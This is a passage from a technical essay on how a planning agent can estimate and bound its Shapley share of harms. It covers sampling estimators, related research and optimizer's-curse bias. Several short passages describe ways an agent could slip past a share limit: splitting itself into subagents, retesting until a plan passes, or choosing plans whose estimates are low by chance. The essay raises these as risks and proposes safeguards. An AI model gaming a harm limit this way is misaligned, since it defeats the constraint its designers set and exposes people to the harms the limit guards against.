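The gain is smaller for the factory releasing 7 units. It is pivotal after half of the single factories, all of the pairs and half of the groups of three, and it is never pivotal when it arrives first or last, so only groups of one and three leave any uncertainty. Taking an equal number of samples from each group size reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.24/m to 0.10/m, so the agent needs fewer than half as many samples for the same precision. Sampling only the two uncertain sizes would reduce the variance to 0.04/m, but the agent would first have to find out which sizes those are.

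Another method pairs each joining order with its reverse and averages the agent's contribution over the two. If all the harm comes from reactions between two agents' chemicals, a single pair gives the agent's exact share. Every agent ahead of it in one order is behind it in the other, so each of its reactions is counted once. *Shapley Values* (2025) analyses paired sampling and also shows that a single order gives correct totals for groups that do not interact. If factories on two separate rivers do separate damage, the estimates for each river's factories add up to that river's harm, but the split among them may still be wrong.

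Pairing each order with its reverse can also be useless. In the river example, the threshold of 12 is just over half the total release of 23. The factory releasing 7 is pivotal exactly when the factories ahead of it release between 5 and 11 units. The other four release 16 in all, so those behind it then also release between 5 and 11. The reverse order therefore always gives the same answer, and checking it adds no information.

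### Fitting all the shares at once

With joining orders, each coalition value informs only one or two agents' estimates. A regression can use it for all of them. Assign each agent i a number x_i, with the numbers adding up to v(N) − v(∅), and choose them to minimise

$$\sum_{S \neq \emptyset,\,N} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S} x_i - \bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

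The x_i that fit best are the Shapley shares. At the snowy junction, the first car alone adds 0.48 to the probability of a crash and the second alone adds 0.08. The two shares must add up to 0.88, which is 0.32 more than 0.48 + 0.08. Least squares splits the 0.32 evenly and gives shares of 0.64 and 0.24, as before.

Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, solves this regression on a random sample of coalitions. It chooses coalitions with probability proportional to their weight in the formula, which favours very small and very large ones. Leverage SHAP, Musco and Witter's modification, samples coalitions in proportion to their leverage, a standard measure of how much one data point can affect a regression. Computing leverage usually takes a lot of work, but Musco and Witter prove that here it is 1 divided by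 the number of coalitions of the same size. The algorithm can therefore pick a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. It also evaluates the complement of each coalition, and never uses the same coalition twice.

With a number of coalition values that grows only slightly faster than the number of agents, Leverage SHAP's fit is close to the best possible with high probability. More precisely, its sum of squares is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. For the shares themselves this implies

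$$\sum_i(\tilde\varphi_i-\varphi_i)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_i \varphi_i^2$$

where φ̃_i is the estimate and γ is the minimum sum of squares divided by the variance of the agents' true shares. If a harm is nearly the sum of separate contributions, γ is small.

This guarantee does little to limit the error in a small share. Suppose one of 100 agents has a share of 0.5 and the rest have 0.005 each. Even if the total squared error is only 1% of the sum of squared shares, the estimates for two of the minor agents could each be wrong by 0.035, seven times their true share. The guarantee is also weaker for threshold harms. In Musco and Witter's experiments, every regression method made larger errors as γ rose. On their four smallest datasets, γ was below 1 in at least three-quarters of cases, but for the five factories on the river it is about 4.6. If all the shares are equal, as with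 the fishermen, the variance is zero and the inequality does not apply.

The gains were measured on the task of explaining predictions, where the players are a model's inputs. Musco and Witter used decision-tree models, for which a special algorithm computes the exact shares. The table shows the mean squared error over 100 runs, as a fraction of the sum of squared shares, with a budget of ten coalition values per player. "Optimised" Kernel SHAP, from a widely used library, also pairs coalitions and avoids repeats.

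| Method | Adult | NHANES | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| Leverage SHAP without pairing | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Joining orders (the same library's version) | 0.013 | 0.0057 | 0.029 |
| Optimised Kernel SHAP | 0.010 | 0.0071 | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0042 | 0.0051 | 0.014 |

Across all the datasets and budgets where the methods differed, Leverage SHAP had half the squared error of optimised Kernel SHAP on average, so a typical error was about 30% smaller. Most of the improvement over basic Kernel SHAP comes from pairing, which cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more. A planner can't count on the same improvement for harms, because pairing doesn't help when the threshold is just over half the total. The version used in the experiments fixes how many coalitions of each size it samples. The proof does not strictly cover this,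 but Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds.

They also added random noise to the coalition values. Leverage SHAP stayed ahead at low and moderate noise, but at the highest levels optimised Kernel SHAP was close and sometimes ahead. Estimates of harm from one simulation per coalition are very noisy, so the choice of estimator may matter less for them than the number of runs. The added noise averaged zero, so the experiment did not test the bias from an optimised baseline.

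Musco and Witter report that Tyler Chen and colleagues have since (2025) put both methods in a single framework and proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP at finite sample sizes. Sampling joining orders is still attractive for a planner that wants only its own share, because it gives a bound on that share that doesn't depend on the unknown γ or the number of other agents.

### Shortcuts for learning agents

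Researchers who train teams of AI agents often need a score for each agent after every attempt at a task, and running tens of thousands of simulations per score would be far too slow. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a language model to act both as a planner that divides up a question and as the workers that answer the parts. The paper gives the Shapley formula but describes calculating it as intractable, so SHARP instead masks one worker's contribution, leaves everything else in place and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The worker's credit is the original result minus the new one.

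This is the leave-one-out contribution, although the paper describes it as an approximation of the Shapley value. If two workers find the same crucial date, masking either one leaves the answer correct, so both get a credit of 0. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits, so it also gets 0 if no other worker has a positive credit. Applied to harm, the formula would give each of the three men at the cliff a share of 0, the failure the Shapley value was meant to avoid.

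SHARP seems to work for its intended purpose. The paper reports an average improvement of 14% over other multi-agent methods on four question-answering benchmarks. Each agent also receives a reward for the team's success, so a worker with no individual credit still learns from a correct answer. The results are therefore evidence that SHARP's combined reward is useful in training, but they don't show that its credits are close to Shapley shares.

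*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) also starts with a leave-one-out score, which compares what happened with what a learned model predicts if one agent acts at random. An optional step then estimates Shapley values from 12 or 15 randomly chosen coalitions. But the test environments have only two or three agents, and so only four or eight possible coalitions, so calculating the values exactly would have taken less computation.

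The printed algorithm also contains an error. It multiplies each sampled marginal contribution by its Shapley weight and adds up the results, without correcting for how often it draws each coalition. With two agents, two coalitions lack a given agent, and each has weight 1/2. If the algorithm draws uniformly, 15 draws add up to 7.5 times the true share on average. The published scores for the two-agent grid world, 4.867 and 5.333, do add up to the correct total of 10.20, so the code presumably does something different. But the paper elsewhere gives the same two numbers as the loss when each agent alone acts at random, and its comparison with the leave-one-out method lists 4.20 and 5.80. These figures make it hard to tell what the Shapley step changed.

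Weinberg reports that scores varied by less than 0.05 across random seeds. This checks for noise, but it would not detect a learned model that is wrong in the same way each time. The random baseline takes little compute and needs no optimisation, but it would be a lenient standard for harm, because an agent that drives as dangerously as a random driver would have a share of about 0.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) keeps the full Shapley average but applies it to a narrower question. It measures how much of the effect of changing one action in a past sequence of events passes through each agent's later decisions. In a simulated hospital, a clinician and an AI adviser treat a patient who dies. A different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have led to success with probability 0.82. Of this,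 0.446 comes from the change in the patient's condition and 0.374 from how the clinician and the AI would have responded afterwards. The Shapley value divides the 0.374 between the two.

To compute a coalition's value, the simulation lets its members respond to the changed action while everyone else repeats what they actually did. Holding the others' actions fixed avoids the bias that comes from taking a minimum over noisy estimates. Two agents form only four coalitions, so the researchers didn't need to sample joining orders. They sampled only to estimate the coalition values, using 100 samples for each, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.05 when the outcome is success or failure. They tested 8,728 alternative actions with large effects. The sum of the effects passing through each agent separately differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%, while the Shapley values always added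 up to it. A planner could adapt the method by first simulating the events its plan would lead to, but it would learn only its share of the effect of changing one action, not its share of the whole harm.

*Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Pathfinding Execution Failures* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2023) reduces the computation by discarding coalitions. It studies warehouse robots whose delays hold one another up, and divides the blame among the individual faults instead of the robots. The method looks for "useful repairs", sets of up to k faults whose removal would have improved the system's performance. It then computes Shapley values within each set and combines the results.

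| Method | Average time | Average distance from the exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 7.0 s | 0 |
| Random sampling | 1.07 s | 0.151 |
| Useful repairs, k = 1 | 0.006 s | 0.376 |
| Useful repairs, k = 3 | 0.17 s | 0.170 |
| Useful repairs, k = 4 | 0.59 s | 0.130 |
| Useful repairs, k = 5 | 2.1 s | 0.107 |

With k = 4, the method was faster and more accurate than random sampling, though random sampling would have been more accurate with more samples. With 13 faults, the method took 1.6 seconds, while the exact calculation took 36 seconds.

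With k = 1, the method considers only single repairs, as the leave-one-out test does, and higher values extend that test to small groups. At the cliff, k = 2 is enough, because the car stays put if two men hold back. But if a delay would have persisted after the removal of any four faults, k = 4 gives every fault a score of 0. To save the fish, 91 of the 100 fishermen would have to hold back, so any k below 91 gives every fisherman a score of 0. Sampling 18,400 joining orders would usually put each fisherman's share within 0.0015 of the true 1/100.

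## Evaluating the share for each candidate plan

An agent that samples joining orders can estimate its share of one harm under one plan. Choosing among plans takes much more work, and a sceptic could argue that this makes a share limit useless to a planner. The argument has three premises:

1. A share limit can guide an agent's choice only if the agent can tell which plans comply with it.
2. To tell whether a plan complies, the agent needs the coalition values under that plan.
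3. The agent cannot obtain these values for all its plans before it has to act.

If all three are true, a share limit cannot guide the agent, although an investigator could still use one to judge it afterwards.

The first premise is nearly right, but before it acts, the agent only needs to know which side of the limit its share falls on. Baier and colleagues call this the threshold problem and treat it separately from computing the share. An agent can also obey a limit without evaluating every plan, by rejecting any plan it can't evaluate, but this works only if it knows of at least one plan that complies. Doing nothing may not comply, since each idle bystander in the accident with three victims had a share of 1/3.

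### A new game for every plan

When an agent changes its plan, the value of every coalition that contains it can change. With 20 agents, that means computing 524,288 new values for each candidate plan. The other 524,288 coalitions exclude the agent, so it follows the baseline in them whatever its plan, and their values stay the same as long as the other agents' plans don't change. The planner can compute those values once and reuse them for every candidate plan.

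Sampling needs more joining orders per plan when there are many plans, because the chances of error add up. To have 95% confidence that 1,000 estimates are all within 0.01, the agent can allow each a chance of only 0.05/1,000 of missing. For marginal contributions between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then requires

$$m = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.01^2}\,\ln\frac{2 \times 1{,}000}{0.05} \approx 53{,}000$$

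orders per plan, compared with 18,400 for a single plan. At two coalition values per order, the total is 106 million values. This takes less than two minutes at a million values per second, but 3.4 years at one second per value. If the agent uses the same sampled orders for every plan, it can reuse the values of the coalitions ahead of it, which cuts the time to 1.7 years. (The estimates are then no longer independent, but the calculation only adds up their chances of error, so it still holds.)

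With 16 agents or fewer, sampling is the slower method. Sixteen agents form 65,536 coalitions, while 53,000 orders take 106,000 values.

The number of orders per plan grows slowly with the number of plans, but the number of plans can grow very quickly. An agent with four possible actions at each of ten steps has more than a million plans. Each plan would need about 88,000 orders. At two values per order, that is 1.8 × 10^11 values in total without reuse. Computing them would take about two days at a million values per second, or 5,800 years at one second per value.

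An agent with a share limit can rank its plans by usefulness, which requires no shares, and check them from the top until one complies, instead of evaluating them all. The number of checks isn't known in advance, so the agent can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first plan, 1.25% for the second and so on, which keeps the total at or below 5%. The first plan then needs 21,900 orders and the tenth 53,100. If the tenth plan is the first to comply, the agent has used about 750,000 coalition values, which take nine days at one second each. This method saves no computation if the best complying plan is far down the list.

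A similar shortcut works for Mu and Najib's utility function, which subtracts a multiple of the agent's share from its reward. Shares are never negative under their baseline, so a plan's utility can't exceed its reward. The agent can skip any plan whose reward is below the utility of the best plan it has already evaluated.

### Predicting the other agents

A coalition's value also depends on what its other members plan to do. If the agent can assign probabilities to their plans, it can draw a new set of plans for each joining order it samples. The average marginal contribution then estimates the agent's expected share, and the required number of orders stays the same. As with the firing squad, the designer has to specify whether the limit applies to the expected share or to the largest plausible one. If the others would change their plans in response to the agent's, the values of coalitions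 without the agent also depend on its plan, so it can't reuse them for another candidate plan.

When other agents' behaviour is uncertain, a rule that is fair to someone accused of causing a harm can be dangerous for a planner. *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023) describes a property called Blackstone consistency, which requires that an attribution procedure not assign an agent more responsibility merely because the procedure doesn't know everyone's policy exactly. This gives the accused the benefit of the doubt after the event. A planner that followed the same rule would assign itself a low share whenever it was unsure about the other agents, and could then carry out a plan for which its actual share was over the limit. A cautious planner should use the highest plausible share.

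### Who counts as a player

The agent needs a list of players before it can form coalitions. Suppose robots with the same operator replace two of the three men at the cliff. If each robot is a player, the two robots' shares are 1/3 each and total 2/3. If the operator is a single player, it can push the car over without the third man's help, so its share is 1 and his is 0.

The same question arises about an agent's later self. Suppose an agent plans to unlock a sluice on Monday and open it on Tuesday, and the field floods only if it does both. The agent's share is 1 if it counts as one player, but if its Monday and Tuesday selves count as separate players, each has a share of 1/2 and stays within a limit of 0.6. Under Mu and Najib's baseline, the Monday self's average would give half its weight to the case where the Tuesday self leaves the sluice shut, even though the agent intends to open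 it.

Mu and Najib avoid this problem because a player's strategy covers every state the system can reach, so all the player's later decisions count as its own. Baier and colleagues let the modeller decide how to group states into players. These models fix the list of players at the start, but a plan that launches ten subagents or hands a task to a successor would add players partway through. Different plans would then have different players, so comparing the agent's shares across plans would make little sense.

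One reasonable rule is to treat the planner and everything whose behaviour its plan determines as one player. This clearly includes subagents that carry out instructions, but it is less clear whether it includes a successor that will make its own choices. Someone other than the agent should probably decide what counts as part of the player, since the agent could otherwise split itself up to lower its share. The rule also reduces computation, because merging ten subagents with the planner divides the number of coalitions by 1,024.

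### Theorems about forecasting

Most theorems about forecasting responsibility concern yes-or-no versions of it, and Parker and colleagues use three. *Passive* responsibility is the leave-one-out test, and *contributive* responsibility is the group test that all three men at the cliff meet. An agent is *actively* responsible for a harm if its actions guaranteed the harm whatever the others did, and the harm was not inevitable from the start. None of the three men is actively responsible, because none of them could push the car over alone.

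Parker and colleagues' results do not support the idea that passive or contributive responsibility is harder to forecast than to judge after the event, even though the forecaster doesn't know what the others will do.

| Kind of responsibility | After the event, with every action known | In advance, with only the agent's own plan known |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Polynomial time with the answers to two NP questions | Polynomial time with the answers to polynomially many NP questions |
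| Passive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Contributive | In the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | NP-complete |

Forecasting contributive responsibility may even be easier than judging it after the event, although the entry for judging is only an upper bound, so an easier way to judge may exist. An investigator has to find a group whose actions guaranteed the harm but would not have done so without the agent. A forecaster can skip this search, because an agent that might be contributively responsible might also be passively responsible. At the cliff, men 1 and 2 can push the car over together, but man 2 can't do it alone. If man 3 stands by, man 2 needs man 1's help, and a forecaster must allow for that possibility.

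This result also applies to shares. If nothing is left to chance, an agent has a positive share under Mu and Najib's baseline exactly when it is contributively responsible, since both require a coalition that guarantees the harm with the agent and not without it. An agent can therefore answer one NP-complete question to find out whether any behaviour by the others would give it a positive share. If the answer is no, the plan complies with every limit.

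Parker and colleagues outline how existing planning software could check whether a plan might make an agent responsible for harm. The software runs two copies of the situation. The agent follows its plan in the first and may do anything in the second, while the other agents must act identically in both. If the software finds actions for the other agents that lead to harm in the first copy but not in the second, the agent could be responsible. The software must run one search for each possible starting state. Parker and colleagues leave a full implementation and tests on real planning problems to future work.

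Parker and colleagues' plans are fixed sequences of actions, but many agents choose each action based on what has happened so far. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) extends the definitions to such conditional strategies. LTLf is a logic for describing finite sequences of events. In the paper's example, a robot looking after a plant can water it in the morning, in the evening, both times or never, and it may also rain at either time.

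Suppose the plant should get water exactly once. If the robot waters it in the morning and rain falls in the evening, the robot is passively responsible for the failure, because not watering it would have worked. But if the robot doesn't water it and the day stays dry, the robot is passively responsible for that failure too. Every strategy risks passive responsibility, so a rule that forbids any such risk would rule them all out.

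De Giacomo and colleagues propose a weaker test, called inexcusable passive responsibility. An agent fails it if some other strategy would have prevented the harm and is at least as good in every possible case. Watering only in the morning passes because it is the right choice on a dry day. Not watering at all also passes. They show that every agent has at least one strategy that carries no risk of inexcusable responsibility, so an agent can always obey a rule based on this test.

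Forecasting passive responsibility for a conditional strategy is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula that describes the harm. It is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula that describes the environment, so the time needed can grow as the exponential of an exponential. No polynomial-time method exists for 2EXPTIME-complete problems, even if one exists for NP-complete problems. Forecasting inexcusable responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete in both lengths.

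The time is only polynomial in the size of the strategy, however, which helps an agent with many strategies to check. De Giacomo and colleagues' algorithm for passive responsibility converts the descriptions of the harm and the environment into automata, machines that track, step by step, what has happened so far. It then combines these with a third automaton for the strategy. The first two are the same for every strategy, so an agent could build them once and reuse them.

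Mu and Najib prove that checking a logical formula containing a bound on an agent's numerical share needs at most a polynomial amount of memory, which places the problem in PSPACE. Since the same was already known for a similar logic without shares, they conclude that adding shares makes the problem no harder. But a polynomial limit on memory doesn't guarantee that the check is fast. With 30 agents, their algorithm goes through 537 million coalitions for each plan and solves two minimisation problems for each coalition.

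A planner with a deadline might prefer an algorithm that it can stop at any time. Triantafyllou describes a tree search, tested on three card games, that approximates degrees of responsibility within a fixed amount of computation. An agent could simulate each plan's outcome and apply the search to it. But these degrees extend Chockler and Halpern's definition and are not shares of the harm, so a limit on the agent's Shapley share would have to be restated as a limit on its degree of responsibility.

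### When everyone weighs their share

If the other agents also care about their shares, the calculation becomes circular. One agent's share depends on the others' plans, their plans depend on their own shares, and those shares depend on the first agent's plan.

Mu and Najib deal with this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. They treat the probability of each action in each state as an unknown. An agent will choose at random between two actions only if both give it the same utility, so each random choice provides an equation. They solve these equations, together with the requirement that each agent's probabilities add up to 1, to find the equilibrium. They prove that this too needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

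A planner may not be able to use an equilibrium to predict what the others will do, because there can be several equilibria. Suppose someone pays each man at the cliff 5 for pushing, and each man's payoff is his pay minus 12 times his share of the harm. A man who stands by gets 0.

| Men pushing | Does the car go over? | Each pusher's share | Each pusher's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 0 | 5 |
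| Two | Yes | 1/2 | −1 |
| Three | Yes | 1/3 | 1 |

If one man is pushing, neither of the others wants to join, because whoever joined would have a utility of −1. If all three are pushing, none wants to stop, because he would give up a utility of 1. Both situations are equilibria, but the car goes over only in the second. A man who expects the other two to push will therefore calculate his share correctly and still push. The penalty works less well here because a third pusher reduces the other two men's shares.

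There may also be no equilibrium. Mu and Najib assume that an agent's utility is linear in the probabilities it chooses, and they claim this holds for any harm that consists of reaching a bad state. But they define a coalition's value as the lowest probability of harm that outsiders could achieve, and such a minimum need not be linear.

For example, a photographer in a boat and the skipper of a yacht must each take the north or south channel, and they collide if they choose the same one. The photographer gains 1 if they meet, the skipper gains 1 if they don't, and each subtracts their share of the collision risk. Without this penalty, both would choose at random. The penalty discourages that, because an outsider can avoid a boat on a known route but not one that might take either channel. When the skipper chooses at random, the photographer's share is 0 if he commits to a channel and 1/4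 if he tosses a coin. Both therefore always prefer a fixed route. But no pair of strategies is stable, because the skipper wants to switch if they are in the same channel and the photographer wants to switch if they are in different ones.

A planner that can't rely on an equilibrium has to predict what the other agents will do another way, such as from their past behaviour. It can then compute its plan's share under each of several predictions and use the highest.

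### Clearing plans without computing their shares

The sceptic's second premise is the weakest. For many plans, an agent can show that its share is below the limit with less computation than it would take to find all the coalition values.

Suppose the harm never falls when an agent joins a coalition. This is always true under Mu and Najib's baseline, where an agent that joins stops helping to prevent the harm and follows the plan instead. No share can then be negative. Since the shares add up to the total attributable harm, v(N) − v(∅), no single share can exceed that total:

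$$\varphi_i \le v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

This bound requires only two coalition values, and v(∅) is the same for every plan. If the full plan causes the harm with probability 0.05, the agent's share is at most 0.05, regardless of how many other agents there are or how their actions combine. An agent that cares about harm has to estimate the probability of harm anyway.

The agent can also clear plans with few runs when its simulations involve chance. With a limit of 0.1, it can clear a plan after 101 harmless simulations in a row, whereas sampling joining orders with such simulations takes about 424,000 runs per plan. A plan that causes harm more than a tenth of the time would pass this test less than once in 40,000 attempts, so the total chance of wrongly clearing any of 1,000 plans is below 2.5%. A plan that causes harm one time in a thousand passes 90% of the time, but one that causes harm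 one time in a hundred passes only 36% of the time and would need a longer test that allows a few harmful runs.

The share is an average of marginal contributions, so it also can't exceed the largest of them. This bound is useful when an engineer knows the most the agent could contribute. If a factory's release can add at most 0.02 to the probability of a fish kill, whatever the other factories do, its share is at most 0.02, even if the fish are certain to die. For a deterministic all-or-nothing harm, the largest contribution is either 0 or 1, so the bound helps only if the agent can never be pivotal, which Parker and colleagues' forecasting test can establish.

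Neither bound helps the 100 fishermen. Their harm is certain, and each would be pivotal as the tenth to join, so both bounds are 1 although each man's share is 1/100. But it is often easy to see that some agents contribute at least as much as the planner, meaning that replacing the planner with one of them would never reduce a coalition's harm. Each of these agents has at least as large a share. If there are k of them, counting the planner, then

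$$\varphi_i \le \frac{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}{k}$$

For the fishermen, k is 100 and the bound equals the exact share. For a threshold harm, k is the number of agents that release at least as much as the planner. In the river example, five factories kill the fish if their releases total at least 12 units. The bounds are as follows.

| Release | Factories releasing at least as much | Upper bound | Exact share |
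|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 7/30 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/3 | 7/30 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/15 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 1/15 |

With a limit of 0.25, the bound is enough to show that the two smallest factories comply. The factories releasing 5 and 6 also comply, but showing this requires a more precise calculation.

The first and third bounds can fail if an agent might reduce the harm by joining. In the earlier example of plants A, B and C, the neutraliser from plant C reduced the total harm to 2 units, but plant A's share was 3. An agent in plant A's position with a limit of 2.5 would wrongly approve its plan.

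The first bound also depends on how the designer expresses the limit. At the snowy junction, the first car's share is 0.64 out of an attributable harm of 0.88, or 73%. If the limit applied to that percentage, a very small total harm would not be enough to clear a plan, because the agent might still be responsible for all of it.

### Sampling the plans that remain

The agent can combine the bounds with sampling:

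1. Clear every plan for which at least one of the bounds is at or below the limit.
2. Sample joining orders for the remaining plans, using the same orders for all of them.
3. Clear a plan if its estimated share is below the limit by at least the allowed error, and reject it if the estimate is above the limit by more than that.
4. Treat any other plan as undecided.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans and can compute each coalition value exactly in one second. Finding the total attributable harm of every plan takes 1,001 values, or about 17 minutes. If the bounds clear all but 40 plans, sampling those to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 37,000 orders and 1.5 million values, or 17 days. Sampling all 1,000 plans would take 1.7 years. The simulations are independent, so a thousand processors could sample the 40 plans in about 25 minutes. If each value came from a single noisy simulation,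 the sampling would take about four times as long.

The sceptic's third premise is therefore true for some agents and false for others. A delivery firm planning next month's routes could spare 25 minutes, but a car approaching a junction could not. The car would have to rely on the bounds, or on shares its designers computed in advance for common situations.

The time also depends on how many plans the bounds clear. In most of the remaining plans, either a serious harm is fairly likely and the agent is one of the largest contributors, or it is hard to tell who contributes more, as with networks and safeguards. An agent whose plans are nearly all of this kind gains little from screening.

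With a limit of 0.1 and an error of 0.01, sampling can leave a plan undecided if its true share is between 0.08 and 0.12. Reducing the error to 0.001 narrows this range to between 0.098 and 0.102, but requires sampling about a hundred times as many orders. If the share is exactly 0.1, no amount of sampling is sure to settle it. More computation also doesn't help if the agent is unsure what the other drivers will do. If its share is 0.05 when they brake and 0.3 when they don't, it needs to know more about the drivers.

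If the agent has cleared at least one plan, it can reject all the undecided ones and lose only the extra benefit they offered. If it has cleared none, and can't clear doing nothing, it can't use the limit to choose. The designer needs to provide a rule for that case in advance, such as taking the plan with the lowest expected harm or referring the decision to a person.

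## How choosing the best-looking plan favours underestimates

The lowest of several noisy simulation results tends to be too low, which is how an optimised baseline biases a share. The same bias arises when an agent compares many plans and picks one because its estimated share is low. Some plans have low estimates because they are safe, and others because the sampled joining orders happened to include few in which the agent was pivotal. The lowest estimate is usually low partly by chance, so that plan's true share tends to be higher.

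Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions. An executive who always chooses the investment with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same effect for someone minimising a cost, which is closer to what an agent does when it looks for a low share. The agent can underestimate its share this way without intending to, even if it reports every estimate honestly.

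A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) is easy to restate for shares. Let A be the plan with the lowest estimated share and B the plan with the lowest true share. A's estimate is no higher than B's, and A's true share is no lower than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true share) is no greater than B's. B is the same plan whatever the sample contains, so its error averages zero, and A's therefore averages zero or less.

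### One hundred equal plans

Suppose an agent has 100 plans, and its true share of an all-or-nothing harm is 0.20 under each. It estimates each share from 400 joining orders, with exact coalition values, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The share limit is 0.15, so the agent should reject every plan.

| Plans | Average gap between the lowest estimate and the true share, in standard errors | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one plan passes |
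|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.183 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.169 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.150 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.135 | over 99% |

These figures assume that the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each plan has only a 0.6% chance of passing, but among 1,000 plans about six pass on average.

The bias is largest when all the plans have the same true share. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give the average bias for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. It falls from 0.85 standard errors when the values are equal to 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two cases because of a mistake in the simulation. With a standard error of 0.02, plans with true shares of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 would therefore produce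 an average underestimate of about 0.01.

Under a share limit, the agent chooses the most useful plan that passes, which may not be the one with the lowest estimate. The choice still favours underestimates, because a plan over the limit can pass only if its estimate is too low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans have a true share of 0.10 and the other 990 have 0.20. All ten safe plans will almost certainly pass, along with about six of the others. If usefulness is unrelated to harm, the agent chooses a plan over the limit more than a third of the time. If the more harmful plans are also more useful, as may well be the case when safety costs money, it chooses one over the limit almost every time.

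The damage is limited, however, because plans far over the limit almost never pass. With 400 orders, a plan passes about 30% of the time if its true share is 0.16, about 6% of the time if it is 0.18, and less than once in 100,000 attempts if it is 0.25. Sampling more orders also helps. Using 40,000 per plan reduces the standard error to 0.002, and the lowest of 100 estimates then averages 0.195.

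### Checking the chosen plan again

The simplest remedy is to discard the estimate of the chosen plan's share and make a new one from 400 new joining orders. Because these orders weren't used to choose the plan, the new estimate averages 0.20, and the plan passes again only 0.6% of the time. The agent has already sampled 40,000 orders for its 100 plans, so the check adds 1% to the sampling.

Researchers running experiments often can't collect new data so easily. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares ways to correct bias in the winner's estimated effect when a company tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best result. One method splits the data, using one part to choose the winner and the other to estimate its effect. Another, called cross-fitting, then swaps the two parts and averages the results. In simulations with two treatments, cross-fitting removed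 bias best when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they were very different. An agent with a simulator can avoid this compromise because it can use all its old orders to choose a plan and generate new ones to check it.

An unbiased estimate is still uncertain. A plan with a true share of 0.16 has about a 30% chance of passing the new check, about the same as with the old one. Berman and colleagues point out that correcting the bias can increase the variance, which makes it harder to be confident about the winner.

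The check also loses its value if the agent can repeat it until a plan passes. An agent that keeps retesting a plan with a true share of 0.20, and looks only at the latest 400 orders, will get an estimate of 0.15 or less after about 161 attempts on average. If it averages all the orders it has sampled for that plan, the chance that the plan ever passes is at most about 1.2%.

Moving on to other plans is less dangerous if each one must pass both an initial test and a fresh check. With 1,000 plans at 0.20, about six pass the initial test, and the chance that at least one of them also passes the check is about 4%. With a million plans, dozens would pass both. The designer should therefore fix the number of checks in advance or make each successive check stricter.

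### Leaving a margin for every plan

Another remedy is to clear a plan only if its estimate is below the limit by a set margin. The estimate plus the margin is an upper confidence bound. If the bounds for all the plans hold at once, the bound for the chosen plan holds too, however the agent chose it.

The drawback is that the margin is large. For 100 plans with 400 orders each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.10 at 95% confidence. Under a limit of 0.15, only plans with estimates of about 0.05 or less can pass. A plan with a true share of 0.10 is well within the limit, but it would pass less than once in a thousand attempts.

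If each contribution is either 0 or 1, the agent can replace Hoeffding's inequality with the binomial distribution and accept estimates up to about 0.09 with the same confidence. A plan with a true share of 0.05 would then almost always pass, and one with a true share of 0.10 would pass about a third of the time.

Instead of guaranteeing 100 bounds and using only one, the agent could calculate an interval for the winner alone. Berman and colleagues describe a method for this by Andrews and colleagues, which takes into account that the option won. When the options are close together, this interval can be infinitely long. A hybrid version uses bounds for all the options to keep the interval finite, but it was overly cautious in Berman and colleagues' simulations. The curse is also strongest when the options are close, so an agent with many similar plans would gain least from this approach.

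### Using the same orders for every plan

If the agent uses the same joining orders for every plan, its errors will usually be similar across plans. An unlucky sample then makes all the plans look better or all look worse, which distorts the comparison between them less. Smith and Winkler note that positively correlated errors reduce the expected disappointment.

If the correlation between any two plans' errors is 0.75, the standard error of the difference between two estimates falls from 0.028 to 0.014. The agent's chance of correctly ranking a plan with a share of 0.18 ahead of one with 0.20 rises from about 76% to 92%. The lowest of the 100 estimates averages 0.175 instead of 0.15, and the chance that at least one plan wrongly passes falls from 46% to 8%.

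But the average number of plans that wrongly pass is still 0.62, because each plan's chance of passing is unchanged. Wrong passes therefore happen less often, but when any occur, about eight plans pass together on average, compared with one or two when the errors are independent. The agent can't detect such a mistake by comparing its plans, since the same unrepresentative orders make many of them look safe. If a fisherman is pivotal only when he comes tenth, whichever plan he adopts, the errors would be identical across his plans. A fresh sample of orders for the chosen plan would expose this problem, but not a simulator error that affects every plan.

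### Adjusting estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the agent specifies a prior, which describes how it expects the true shares to be distributed. It then combines each estimate with the prior. If both the true shares and the errors are normally distributed, the adjusted share is

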